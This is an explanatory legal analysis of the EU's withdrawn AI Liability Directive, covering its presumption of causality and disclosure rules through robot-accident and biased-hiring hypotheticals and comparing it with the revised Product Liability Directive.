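# The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive: its presumption of causality and its withdrawal

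## What problem was the directive meant to solve, and why did the Commission choose a presumption?

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD) on 28 September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems win compensation in national courts. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so in October 2025, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal.

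The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022) described two main measures. One would have given injured people access to evidence about high-risk AI systems, which are the categories of AI, such as recruitment tools, that face the strictest duties under the EU's AI Act. The other was a "presumption of causality", which would have let a court assume, under set conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system to behave as it did. The AI Act, itself still a draft in 2022, sets safety and transparency rules for AI but gives injured people no compensation, and the directive was meant to address harm that occurred despite those rules.

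The Commission drafts a directive, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, must then agree on a text. The European Parliament's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022) confirms that the two had equal standing on this proposal. After adoption, each member state writes the directive's content into its own law, a step known as transposition, and only then can a claimant rely on the new national rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) allowed two years for transposition. The AILD never reached that step because the Commission withdrew it while Parliament and the Council were still examining the text.

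### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims for compensation between strangers rest on fault-based liability, which requires damage, a fault (a negligent or intentionally harmful act or omission by the defendant), and a causal link between the two. The claimant normally bears the burden of proving all three, so the claim fails if the judge remains unsure whether the defendant's carelessness caused the injury.

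When an AI system is involved, the claimant has to connect a person's fault to the system's output, and that output to the damage. The link between output and damage is often obvious. The link between fault and output is harder to prove, and the presumption was meant to help claimants establish it.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, describes a hypothetical accident. A company runs a fleet of autonomous cleaning robots in a city, with one employee supervising them remotely. A robot fails to recognise a colourful pushchair in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern, drives into it and injures the baby. The robot's vision software may have misread the image, the software's supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install one. The employee may not have been watching, possibly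 because the monitoring screen malfunctioned, or an outsider may have jammed the sensors.

The parents can prove the collision and the injury. To win against the cleaning company, though, they must pick out something the company did wrong and show that it made the robot drive on. Several features of the technology stand in their way:

- **Autonomy.** No human decided in advance that the robot would move forward at that moment, so a human lapse does not translate directly into the movement.
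- **Opacity.** An expert with full logs could rule out some causes, such as jamming, and might notice that a detection failure coincided with the decision to keep moving. The Commission thought it would still probably be impossible to trace the collision to any specific input.
- **The number of parties.** The supplier, the operator and the supervisor each influenced the system, and each can point to the others.

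Proof of this kind is also expensive. Experts surveyed by the Commission's consultants put the extra cost of technical expertise in AI cases at €4,149 on average. For Austria, they expected lawyers' fees to rise by about €6,500 at the low end and €58,000 at the high end. These costs would presumably deter some people from suing.

The Commission did not think every use of AI raised the problem. It left out cases where a system only advises a human, such as when software suggests a diagnosis and a doctor decides, because it reasoned that the claimant can link the harm to the doctor's decision in the ordinary way. This makes sense as a matter of causation, but it offers little to a patient whose doctor reasonably relied on a bad recommendation.

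### The tools available

Legislators have several ways to help a claimant who cannot prove a case, and some weaken the defendant's position more than others.

The mildest option is disclosure of evidence. A court orders the company to hand over relevant records, such as those showing when it last cleaned the robot's sensors. The claimant still has to prove everything, but has better evidence to do it with. Disclosure helps against secrecy but much less against opacity, since the logs may not explain the robot's behaviour to anyone.

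A rebuttable presumption goes further. Once the claimant has met certain conditions, the court must accept another fact as true unless the other side disproves it. The parents would first have to prove, for example, that the company used the robot in poor light, against the instructions. The court would then presume that this lapse caused the robot's error, and the company could rebut this by showing that a passer-by had pushed the machine.

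Under a reversed burden of proof, a company would be liable for what its robot did unless it could show that it had not been at fault. The Commission also considered an irrebuttable presumption, which allows no evidence against the presumed fact.

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault. They show that a particular risk came about (for example, a robot hit a child), and whoever is legally responsible for that risk pays, however careful they were. National laws commonly apply strict liability to cars, aircraft and nuclear plants, on the reasoning that a person who benefits from exposing the public to a danger should bear its cost. Legislators often add compulsory insurance so that the victim gets paid even if the operator is bankrupt. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the maker of a defective part.

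### From the expert group to the staged option

In 2018 the Commission set up an independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which published its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, on 21 November 2019 (Inside Privacy). The group found that new technologies could make compensation harder to claim and could leave some existing allocations of liability unfair or inefficient. It also recommended a presumption, already found in some national laws, that a defendant's breach of a safety rule caused the harm. The Commission credited the group with this idea when it drew up its own presumption.

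On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution, drafted by the German member Axel Voss, asking the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance. For other systems, Parliament favoured fault-based liability with the burden of proof reversed, so that an operator would avoid liability only by proving it was not at fault. Such a resolution does not bind the Commission on the content of its proposal.

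A public consultation followed from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022 and drew 233 responses. About three quarters of those who answered the question agreed that victims could struggle to prove claims involving opaque and complex AI. Of 85 businesses, 35 agreed and 24 disagreed.

Respondents disagreed about the remedies. Of 88 citizens, 68 favoured identical strict liability rules across the EU. The seven consumer organisations that replied wanted strict liability only as a common minimum, so that individual countries could go further. More businesses opposed a common minimum (59 of 84) than opposed fully uniform rules (35 of 84). Most businesses also opposed reversing the burden of proof (54 of 86).

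The presumption of causality was less unpopular with businesses. For developers that had broken their safety duties, 36 of 86 opposed it and 26 supported it, while supporters slightly outnumbered opponents for professional users of AI. Authorities from only five member states took part, and at a later workshop most governments were waiting to see what the Commission would propose.

The Commission drew up three options. Option 1 eased the burden of proof through disclosure and presumptions. Option 2 added strict liability for a short list of uses that put bystanders at serious risk, such as autonomous drones or vehicles, possibly with compulsory insurance. Option 3 combined the measures of option 1 with a later review of strict liability. The Commission chose option 3 and called it a staged approach.

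The European Commission's main argument for a presumption over a reversed burden of proof was that people harmed by AI should have the same protection as people harmed by anything else. A general reversal would have given someone injured by a robot an advantage over someone injured by a careless cyclist. A rebuttable presumption also fitted more easily into national laws that require claimants to prove their own case, and the Commission doubted that governments would accept anything stronger.

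It also cited businesses' opposition. This fits poorly with its statement, a few pages later, that potential defendants' interest in preserving compensation gaps "should not define public policy".

Every member state already imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities, so equal treatment could just as well mean extending it to dangerous AI. The Commission's objection was that it was too early to do so. Most of the relevant products were not yet on the market, which made it hard to define in a statute which ones the regime should cover, and insurers said they lacked the accident data to price the risk.

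So the proposal deferred the question. Five years after the end of the transposition period, the Commission would have had to report on whether operators of certain AI systems should face strict liability and whether they needed insurance. Member states would have had two years to transpose the directive, so the report could have come up to seven years after it entered into force.

In the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), the internal board that vets draft impact assessments said options 1 and 3 appeared identical, since the Commission could review any law once better evidence existed. It also criticised the draft for ignoring Parliament's request for a reversed burden of proof. The published assessment gives reasons for rejecting a reversed burden and defends option 3 as a more deliberate, forward-looking review, but the first stage of option 3 remained in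 substance the same as option 1.

The Commission's choice remained disputed. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* reported that Parliament's research service later criticised the analysis of the options as insufficient. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for Parliament, again advocated strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator answerable to the victim.

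### The economic case

The Commission presented the AILD as a measure for the single market as much as for victims. In a 2020 survey of European companies, 43% of those that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the most frequently named one. A law that makes suing easier does not obviously help firms that fear being sued, but the Commission argued that firms suffer chiefly from not knowing how courts will treat AI, and that they can insure against a predictable risk.

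The Commission also warned that businesses and victims would face 27 different liability regimes if the EU did nothing. National AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned plans to clarify liability. But national liability laws differ for every product, and the scrutiny board asked why such differences justified a law for AI alone. The proposal set only minimum rules, so countries could have kept their own reversed burdens of proof or strict liability. The Commission acknowledged that this would not create an entirely level playing field.

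The Commission's main estimate was that the directive would add about €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. It started from a forecast that uncertain and divergent liability rules would affect between €10.2 billion and €21.3 billion of that market, and took 5% of each figure.

The Commission took its 5% figure from a consultants' study of six uses of AI, including delivery robots and automated lawnmowers. The study had projected that a package including some strict liability would raise the value of production for cross-border trade by 5 to 7%. The Commission applied the bottom of that range to all the affected sectors, although its proposal included no strict liability, and called the result conservative. Its scrutiny board pointed out that the study had not modelled the options as the draft described them, and found too little evidence for the claim that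 benefits to business would exceed costs.

The Commission expected liability insurance premiums to rise by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year across the EU. It thought claimants would save about €2,000 in each case where the new rules applied, while a business defending such a case might have to spend €200 to €1,600 more.

The Commission acknowledged that all of these were projections. It knew of no court cases in which the problem had yet arisen and could not measure its scale. Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) recommended rejecting the proposal in May 2025, partly on the grounds that the assessment relied on hypothetical scenarios and lacked market data, according to a summary by Digital Policy Alert.

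The objection is fair about the numbers, but it has less force against the legal reasoning. We can see that the parents in the robot example would struggle even if we don't know how many such accidents will happen. Frequency matters more to whether the EU needed to act in 2022. On that question, the Commission made its own case harder to defend, because it treated the shortage of AI products on the market as a reason to postpone strict liability but not the presumption.

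## How would a claimant have used the disclosure order and the presumption?

In a hypothetical case under the proposed AI Liability Directive, 200 people apply for one job. The employer's recruitment system shortlists 10 and automatically rejects the other 190, whose applications nobody reads. The company that developed the system (its "provider") trained it on old hiring records in which nearly all the successful candidates were men, and never checked the records for bias. One rejected applicant, a woman who met every stated requirement, wants compensation for the salary she has missed.

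A claimant would still have sued under national law. The Commission's proposal created no new right to compensation and left national courts to decide which kinds of damage a defendant must pay for and what standard of proof to apply. Article 3 would have helped her obtain evidence, and Article 4 would have let the court presume one step of her case.

### Claims within the rules

Article 1 limited the directive to fault-based claims outside contract. The applicant has no contract with the provider, so a claim against the provider for careless development would be covered. Claimants could have been individuals, businesses, heirs, insurers that had taken over a victim's claim, or representatives acting for several victims. The defendant could have been anyone at fault, potentially including a public authority.

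The directive would have applied only to damage that occurred after the deadline for writing it into national law. It would not have covered criminal liability or changed the EU's rules on transport liability, victims' rights under product liability law, or the liability exemptions for online intermediaries.

The exclusion of systems that only advise a human appears in recital 15, one of the numbered explanations before the articles. It does not affect the applicant, because the software rejected her without human involvement.

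### Getting the evidence

The applicant doesn't know how the provider trained its system. The AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep documentation, but gives injured people no right to see it. Article 3 would have filled that gap only for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools.

She would first have had to ask the provider or the employer for the evidence. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure before suing anyone, provided she presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. She might have shown that her rejection arrived within minutes, that she was qualified, and that nine of the ten people on the shortlist were men.

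Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, a policy brief for the German think tank cep, objected that the Commission had not explained what "plausibility" meant. They also feared that companies would use disclosure requests to learn about a competitor's product, since a request carries less financial risk than a lawsuit. They noted that under a similar disclosure rule in German competition law, the Federal Court of Justice requires only a certain probability, based on concrete evidence, that the claim exists. The applicant would probably have met that standard.

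A court could have ordered disclosure only of evidence that was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set that would prove a breach of the AI Act. It would have had to consider trade secrets, and could have restricted access to documents and hearings to a small number of people. If the claimant had sued only the employer, she could have obtained evidence from the provider only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the employer.

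Courts could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence, but under Article 3 only someone who had already sued could request this. Before suing, a potential claimant would have needed another rule of national law to stop the provider deleting its records.

If a defendant in a damages claim had defied a disclosure order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. In this case, that breach would have been the provider's failure to use suitable training data. The provider could still have rebutted the presumption. The presumption would not have arisen if the provider had only refused the claimant's private request, before a court was involved.

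In *Proposed AI Liability Directive*, Varošanec and Vellinga (2023) saw a loophole in this, since a company with valuable trade secrets might prefer to accept the presumption and pay. That would keep its system's flaws hidden and weaken its motive to fix them. This would have harmed other users of the system much more than the applicant, who would have got the finding of breach she wanted the documents for.

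In the most detailed critique of the text, a July 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI), Bertolini thought it arbitrary that defying a court order would lead only to a presumption of fault, when causation can be at least as hard to prove. He also expected the procedure to be so slow and expensive that only people with large claims would use it.

Even a complete file may not explain the rejection. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) pointed out that the evidence concerned compliance with the AI Act. The parties would therefore look for a person who had neglected a duty and would not find out what produced a discriminatory output. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) examined the difficulties of proof an expert would face even with the defendant's documentation, training data and logs.

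### The link the court would presume

Article 4 was meant for this remaining difficulty. A court would apply the presumption of causality if three conditions were met:

1. The claimant had proved that the defendant, or someone for whose behaviour the defendant was responsible, was at fault by breaching a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The duty could come from EU or national law. The court could also presume the breach if the defendant had defied a disclosure order.
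2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

The court would then presume the link between fault and output:

> Fault — **presumed** → AI output — proved by the claimant → damage

The first condition would exclude breaches unrelated to the harm. The Commission gave the example of a provider that fails to file documents with an authority, a breach that someone claiming for a physical injury could not rely on. In the applicant's case the connection is fairly clear, because the AI Act's data rules require providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It would be less clear if the records had instead contained too few people who trained through apprenticeships, because a court might doubt that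 the data rules exist to protect those applicants' earnings.

For the second condition, the Commission gave the example of a system that causes damage outside the area where its operator is allowed to use it. Breaching that limit probably influenced what the system did there. Similarly, records dominated by successful men are reasonably likely to have lowered a woman's ranking.

How much the presumption helped a claimant would have depended on how much easier it was to show that something was "reasonably likely" than to meet the court's usual standard of proof, which the proposal left to national law. Irish courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not, while German courts in principle require the judge to be convinced of it. The presumption would therefore have helped a claimant more in Germany than in Ireland.

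### Which breaches counted

Article 4(2) contained a closed list for claims against providers of high-risk systems. The claimant had to prove at least one of these failings, unless the court presumed it after a defied order:

- The training, validation or testing data did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria.
- The design did not meet its transparency requirements.
- The design did not allow people to oversee the system effectively.
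- The system was not accurate, robust or secure enough for its purpose.
- The provider did not immediately correct a system that broke the rules, or withdraw or recall it where appropriate.

The court would also consider what the provider had done to manage risks. Failing to keep logs is not on the list, although missing logs could make every other failing harder to prove. The claimant would rely on the first item.

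Article 4(3) covered companies that use high-risk systems professionally, such as the employer. In the 2022 text, they were at fault if they ignored the instructions for use, failed to monitor or suspend the system as required, or fed it irrelevant data under their control. According to recital 26, breaches of other EU or national duties could also count against them. If the instructions told the employer to check a sample of rejections and it never did, the claimant could have sued the employer as well.

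In July 2024, after legislators had settled the AI Act, the Commission circulated an updated text to member states. It replaced "user" with the AI Act's term "deployer" and corrected the cross-references. It also required a deployer's input data to be sufficiently representative as well as relevant, and listed failure to monitor or suspend a system as a separate item. The three conditions in Article 4(1) stayed the same.

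The final AI Act also required some deployers, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, to assess the effect on fundamental rights. According to a Council of the European Union document, this was because risks can come from how a deployer uses a system as well as from its design. The update did not add this duty to Article 4(3), though a claimant could have argued that it was one of the other duties in recital 26.

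### Limits and rebuttal

Under Article 4(4), the court would not apply the presumption to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to document their systems and disclose the records. Kullas and Harta thought defendants would struggle to use the exception, because they would have to prove what the claimant had access to and could not ask the court to order her to disclose anything.

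For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4(5) would have allowed the presumption only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. The claimant would not have had to explain the technology or why it made the link hard to prove. Kullas and Harta wanted the Commission to define "excessively difficult" because the presumption depended on that term in these cases.

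Article 4(6) would have protected people who used AI privately. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with the conditions in which the system operated, or had failed to set those conditions when they were required and able to do so. Someone who switched on a robot lawnmower as intended would not have faced the presumption.

Any defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The provider in the recruitment case might retrain the system on suitable data and show that it still ranked the applicant outside the top ten.

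### From a rejection to a lost salary

If the provider cannot do that, the court accepts that the poor data led to the rejection. The applicant must still prove that the rejection cost her money, and the presumption does not cover this. A place on the shortlist would have given her only a chance of getting the job, which would have been 10% if all ten candidates on it had equal prospects.

French courts can treat a lost chance as damage in its own right and award a matching share of what was at stake. If a claimant had a one-in-ten chance of getting a job and a year's salary of €40,000 was at stake, the award would be €4,000. German courts generally do not compensate a lost chance as such, so she would have to prove that she would have got the job, which would be hard with a one-in-ten chance.

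The difference also affects whether the presumption applies, because its third condition requires her to show that the rejection caused the damage. She can clearly show this if the law recognises a lost chance as damage. She can't if the damage has to be the lost salary, so the presumption never applies to that part of her claim. She might recover something for the insult of being discriminated against, but that would also depend on national law.

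If the system instead gave every applicant a score, and a recruiter read the scores before deciding whom to reject, the case would appear to fall outside the directive under recital 15. The applicant would then lose both the disclosure order and the presumption. Tracing the harm to the recruiter's decision may be enough for a claim against the employer, but it would not help her show why the provider's software scored her badly.

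A court might have looked at how the recruiter actually worked. Kullas and Harta compared this with a December 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. By analogy, a recruiter who rejected everyone below 70 points without reading their applications would not have taken the case outside the directive. However, the judgment interpreted a different law, and courts would have had to decide case by case how much attention from a recruiter was enough.

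### What discrimination law already offers

The applicant has another route that does not depend on new EU liability rules. Under the EU's equality directives of 2000 and 2006, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. The directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

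If women made up half of the 200 applicants but only one of the ten shortlisted, a court might well shift the burden of proof to the employer. The claimant would not have to prove that anyone had broken the AI Act, or explain how the data affected the system. This would help her more against the employer than Article 4 would, and it also works when a recruiter makes the final decision.

The equality directives help claimants less with evidence. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that they give a rejected applicant no right to learn whom the employer hired, although an employer's refusal to give any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. The directives are more favourable to claimants on loss. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court allowed national law to cap an applicant's compensation at three months' salary only if the employer proves that the applicant would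 not have got the job anyway.

The proposed directive would therefore have helped her mainly by giving her access to the system's documentation and an easier claim against the provider, to whom the equality directives do not normally apply. It would also have covered people whom a faulty system rejects for reasons unrelated to a protected characteristic, but they might have struggled to show that the breached duty was meant to protect them.

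### Did the presumption offer enough?

Bertolini argued that the Commission had split causation artificially. He thought it simplistic to treat the link between an AI system's output and the damage as the easy one to prove, because humans and machines increasingly carry out tasks together.

His example is a car whose driver can switch automated driving on and off. The car leaves the road on a bend and hits a parked vehicle. A component may have failed, or the driver may have turned the automation off or ignored a warning to take over. To use the presumption, the owner of the parked vehicle must prove that the AI system's output caused the collision.

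Bertolini saw two ways to read that condition. If the whole car counts as the AI system, the owner meets it easily, but the result comes close to strict liability for any accident that happens while someone is using the technology. If the owner must show that the automation, not the driver, caused the crash, then the owner has to prove the hardest part of the case before the presumption applies, and the presumption adds little.

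The example shows a real ambiguity, though it may not be a common one. The car's records may show who was in control. The robot and recruitment cases also look different, since no human took part in the harmful act. The problem is most serious where control passes back and forth between a person and the system, because the second reading would have given claimants little help there.

He also argued that claimants would have to prove a great deal to gain a presumption that the defendant could still rebut, and so would turn to more favourable national rules. He based this partly on the claim that only breaches of AI-specific duties could trigger the presumption. That is right for providers of high-risk systems, whose relevant duties were set out in a closed list. For other defendants it conflicts with the text, because Article 4(1) refers to any duty of care under EU or national law, and the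 Commission gave traffic rules as an example.

Bertolini compared four options:

1. Withdraw the proposal without replacing it.
2. Adopt it without structural changes.
3. Replace the presumption with a dedicated fault-based rule for high-risk systems, under which the provider or deployer pays unless it proves that it was not at fault.
4. Make providers and deployers of high-risk systems strictly liable, with almost no defences except force majeure (an extraordinary outside event).

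He preferred the fourth, accepted the third as a compromise, and ranked the second below the first. He expected national laws to diverge under either the first or the second. Adopting the text would also have forced courts to combine its concepts of fault and causation with national ones that may not match, as in medical malpractice. He also thought legislators would be slower to pass a better directive once the EU had one, even a weak one.

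The Commission's reasons for choosing "the least interventionist tool" partly answer his criticism. It feared that reversing the burden of proof would discourage companies from developing or using AI. Countries with stronger rules could have kept them. The EU could also still have considered strict liability later, since Article 5 would have required governments to send the Commission data every year for its planned review.

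Bertolini's claim that a weak directive delays a stronger one is a political guess, and he offered little evidence for it beyond the EU's past difficulties in harmonising private law. His argument that the text gave claimants too little is better supported. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, likewise called the Commission's approach half-hearted. But the two disagreed about how to strengthen it. Bertolini wanted to confine the rules to high-risk systems, whereas Hacker (2024), in a study for Parliament, proposed extending them to general-purpose AI and other software, and combining fault-based with strict liability.

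Under either of Bertolini's preferred options, the rejected applicant would not have had to prove that the provider broke the AI Act. The applicant would still not have known what a one-in-ten chance of a job is worth, because he too would have left national law to determine which kinds of damage victims can recover.

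## Did the revised Product Liability Directive make the proposal unnecessary?

In September 2022, the Commission proposed both the AI Liability Directive (AILD) and a replacement for the EU's 1985 directive on defective products. Parliament and the Council adopted the replacement in October 2024. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD), makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause, however careful they were, and expressly covers software. Opponents of the AILD concluded that the EU did not need a second law.

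### Who can claim, against whom and for what

Only individuals have a right to compensation under the revised PLD, though heirs, insurers that have taken over a victim's claim, and representatives can sue in their place. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public has a right to expect. The court considers foreseeable misuse, cybersecurity and whether the product can keep learning after its sale. According to the recitals, if a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

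Under the revised directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects.

Information is not a product, which could matter for chatbots. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper column was not a defective product when it wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, rather than minutes. Someone harmed by similar advice from a chatbot could argue that the software was defective, and the provider would reply that only the information was wrong. The AILD might not have helped either, because its recital 15 left out systems that only advise a human.

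The victim can sue the manufacturer of the product, the manufacturer of a defective component, or a company that sells the product under its own name. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable too. If it has neither, the firm that stores and ships the product is liable. Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable only if they fail to identify a responsible company within a month of the victim's request. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer.

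The revised PLD covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers loss of data not used for work, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and things used only for work. Victims can recover resulting financial losses, such as lost wages after an injury. The directive also removes the old €500 deductible for property damage, as Januschewsky noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses.

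### Proving the defect

In the Commission's example of the cleaning robot that hit a pushchair, the parents could sue the robot's manufacturer without finding out who had been careless, but they would still have to prove that the robot was defective.

Article 9 of the revised Directive helps claimants get evidence. Once they have sued and presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in a form that is easy to understand. It can also make the manufacturer compile new documents from its records. The rule applies to every kind of product, whereas the AILD's disclosure rule covered only high-risk AI systems. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence from the claimant, which the AILD did not provide for.

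Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

According to the recitals, a product breaks a safety rule in this sense if it lacks logging functions that the law requires. A provider's failure to keep logs could not trigger the AILD's presumption. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. The parents could say that driving into a pushchair is just as obvious a malfunction, but the manufacturer might answer that the matching pattern on the banner would have fooled any camera.

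Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If a case remains excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the court also presumes a defect or its causal link to the damage if the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

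This is better for the parents than Article 4 of the AILD, which would have helped them only after they had proved a breach of duty or the court had presumed one.

### Defences

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This defence is narrower for software, because a manufacturer that can still update its product remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply necessary safety updates. It is not responsible if the owner fails to install an update it supplied.

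Manufacturers can also use the "development risk defence" by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while it remained under their control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

An AI provider might argue in its defence that nobody could have foreseen a particular failure, but this is in tension with the recital on unexpected behaviour. Courts could reconcile the two by asking whether anyone could have discovered that the system was prone to dangerous errors, rather than whether anyone could have predicted the specific failure. A robot manufacturer whose tests showed that the cameras sometimes missed camouflaged objects could not then use that defence.

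Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The AILD would have done little for victims where the defence succeeds, since it is hard to call a company negligent for missing a defect nobody could have found.

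### When the new rules apply

The revised PLD applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after 9 December, while the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction published in May 2026 closed this gap.

Whether the revised directive applies depends on when the product was placed on the market, not when the accident happened. A person injured in 2030 by a robot sold in 2025 will have to rely on the old rules, unless the robot was later changed so substantially that the law treats it as a new product. According to the recitals, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a change.

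Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the revised directive, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an early stage. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

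In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot sue a company on the basis of the directive alone. Courts must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough if, for example, the national statute clearly excludes software.

### How the two laws compare

| | Revised PLD | Proposed AILD |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | A defect, regardless of fault | Fault, under national law |
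| Claimants | Individuals | Individuals and businesses |
| Defendants | Manufacturers and, in some cases, others in the supply chain | Anyone at fault, including companies that use AI |
| Types of damage | Death, injury, damage to property, loss of private data | Whatever national law compensates, potentially including discrimination and purely financial loss |
| Systems subject to disclosure | All products, including all AI systems sold commercially | High-risk AI systems |
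| When a court can order disclosure | After the victim sues, and only from the defendant | Also before the victim sues, and from some companies that are not defendants |
| What the court presumes | The defect, its causal link to the damage, or both | The causal link between the fault and the AI system's output; also the fault itself, if the defendant defies a disclosure order |
| Stricter national rules | Generally not allowed | Allowed |

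### Claims that only the proposal would have helped

The revised PLD's recitals list discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial loss as harms that do not by themselves create liability, so the applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system could not use the directive to claim her lost salary. If the rejection made her ill, she could point to medically recognised psychological harm, but she would still have to show that the software was unsafe, not just unfair. EU equality and data protection laws offer compensation for some of these harms, and the AILD would have added access to evidence and help with proving causation.

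The revised PLD leaves a wider gap for purely financial loss, but the AILD would have filled less of it than its defenders implied. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gave the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses that an AI agent causes. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand will be liable under the revised PLD if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. The AILD excluded contractual claims, so it would not have helped a customer enforce a contract with the bank. It might have helped the customer sue an outside developer, if national law allowed the claim. German courts compensate purely financial loss outside contract only in limited cases, such as when the defendant broke a statute meant to protect the claimant's finances.

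Businesses cannot claim under the revised PLD. If a delivery robot smashes a company's shop window, the company has to rely on national law. Self-employed people can claim for some losses. A photographer who uses one laptop for work and family can claim for the laptop if a defective program destroys it, but not for any files she uses for work. Both the photographer and the company could have used the AILD if they could show fault.

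The remaining gap concerns deployers, the companies that use AI systems professionally. They are not liable under the revised PLD unless they also count as manufacturers, for instance because they developed their own system or substantially modified someone else's. This matters less when the system is defective, because the manufacturer owes the parents full compensation even if the cleaning company's carelessness also contributed to the accident.

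But if the manufacturer had supplied an update that fixed the robot's vision and the cleaning company never installed it, the manufacturer would probably not be liable. The parents would need to sue the cleaning company for negligence and prove that the missing update made the robot keep driving. The AILD's presumption was designed for this kind of case, and the revised PLD does not replace it.

### Superfluous or premature?

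Parliament's internal market committee, IMCO, nevertheless rejected the AILD outright on 20 May 2025. It adopted its opinion by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The opinion was advice to the legal affairs committee, which was in charge of the proposal.

The opinion's rapporteur was Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported that he thought new legislation would harm businesses and wanted to see the full effect of the revised PLD first. He also argued in his draft that the AILD could weaken innovation and competitiveness across the EU, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*.

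Industry was unhappy even with the revised PLD. In an entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026), the German industry federation BDI complained that changes including the removal of liability caps would upset a balanced system to manufacturers' disadvantage, create legal uncertainty and invite abusive claims. It asked for a narrow interpretation of the new rules and better protection for trade secrets. Companies with these worries had little reason to welcome the additional disclosure duties and presumptions in the proposed AI Liability Directive.

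The two directives would have overlapped. After a single accident, the provider of a high-risk system could have faced both a product liability claim and a negligence claim, with different rules on what it had to disclose and what the court would presume. The extra cost is harder to establish, because the Commission based its estimates on little evidence.

Waiting for the revised PLD to take effect would have taken years. The Commission's first evaluation is due by December 2030, and by then courts may have decided few cases about products sold after December 2026. The evaluation must cover the costs and benefits of transposition, a comparison with other OECD countries and the availability of insurance. It could show how well the new presumptions work for injured people, but it would show much less about discrimination or careless deployers, because the directive excludes those claims.

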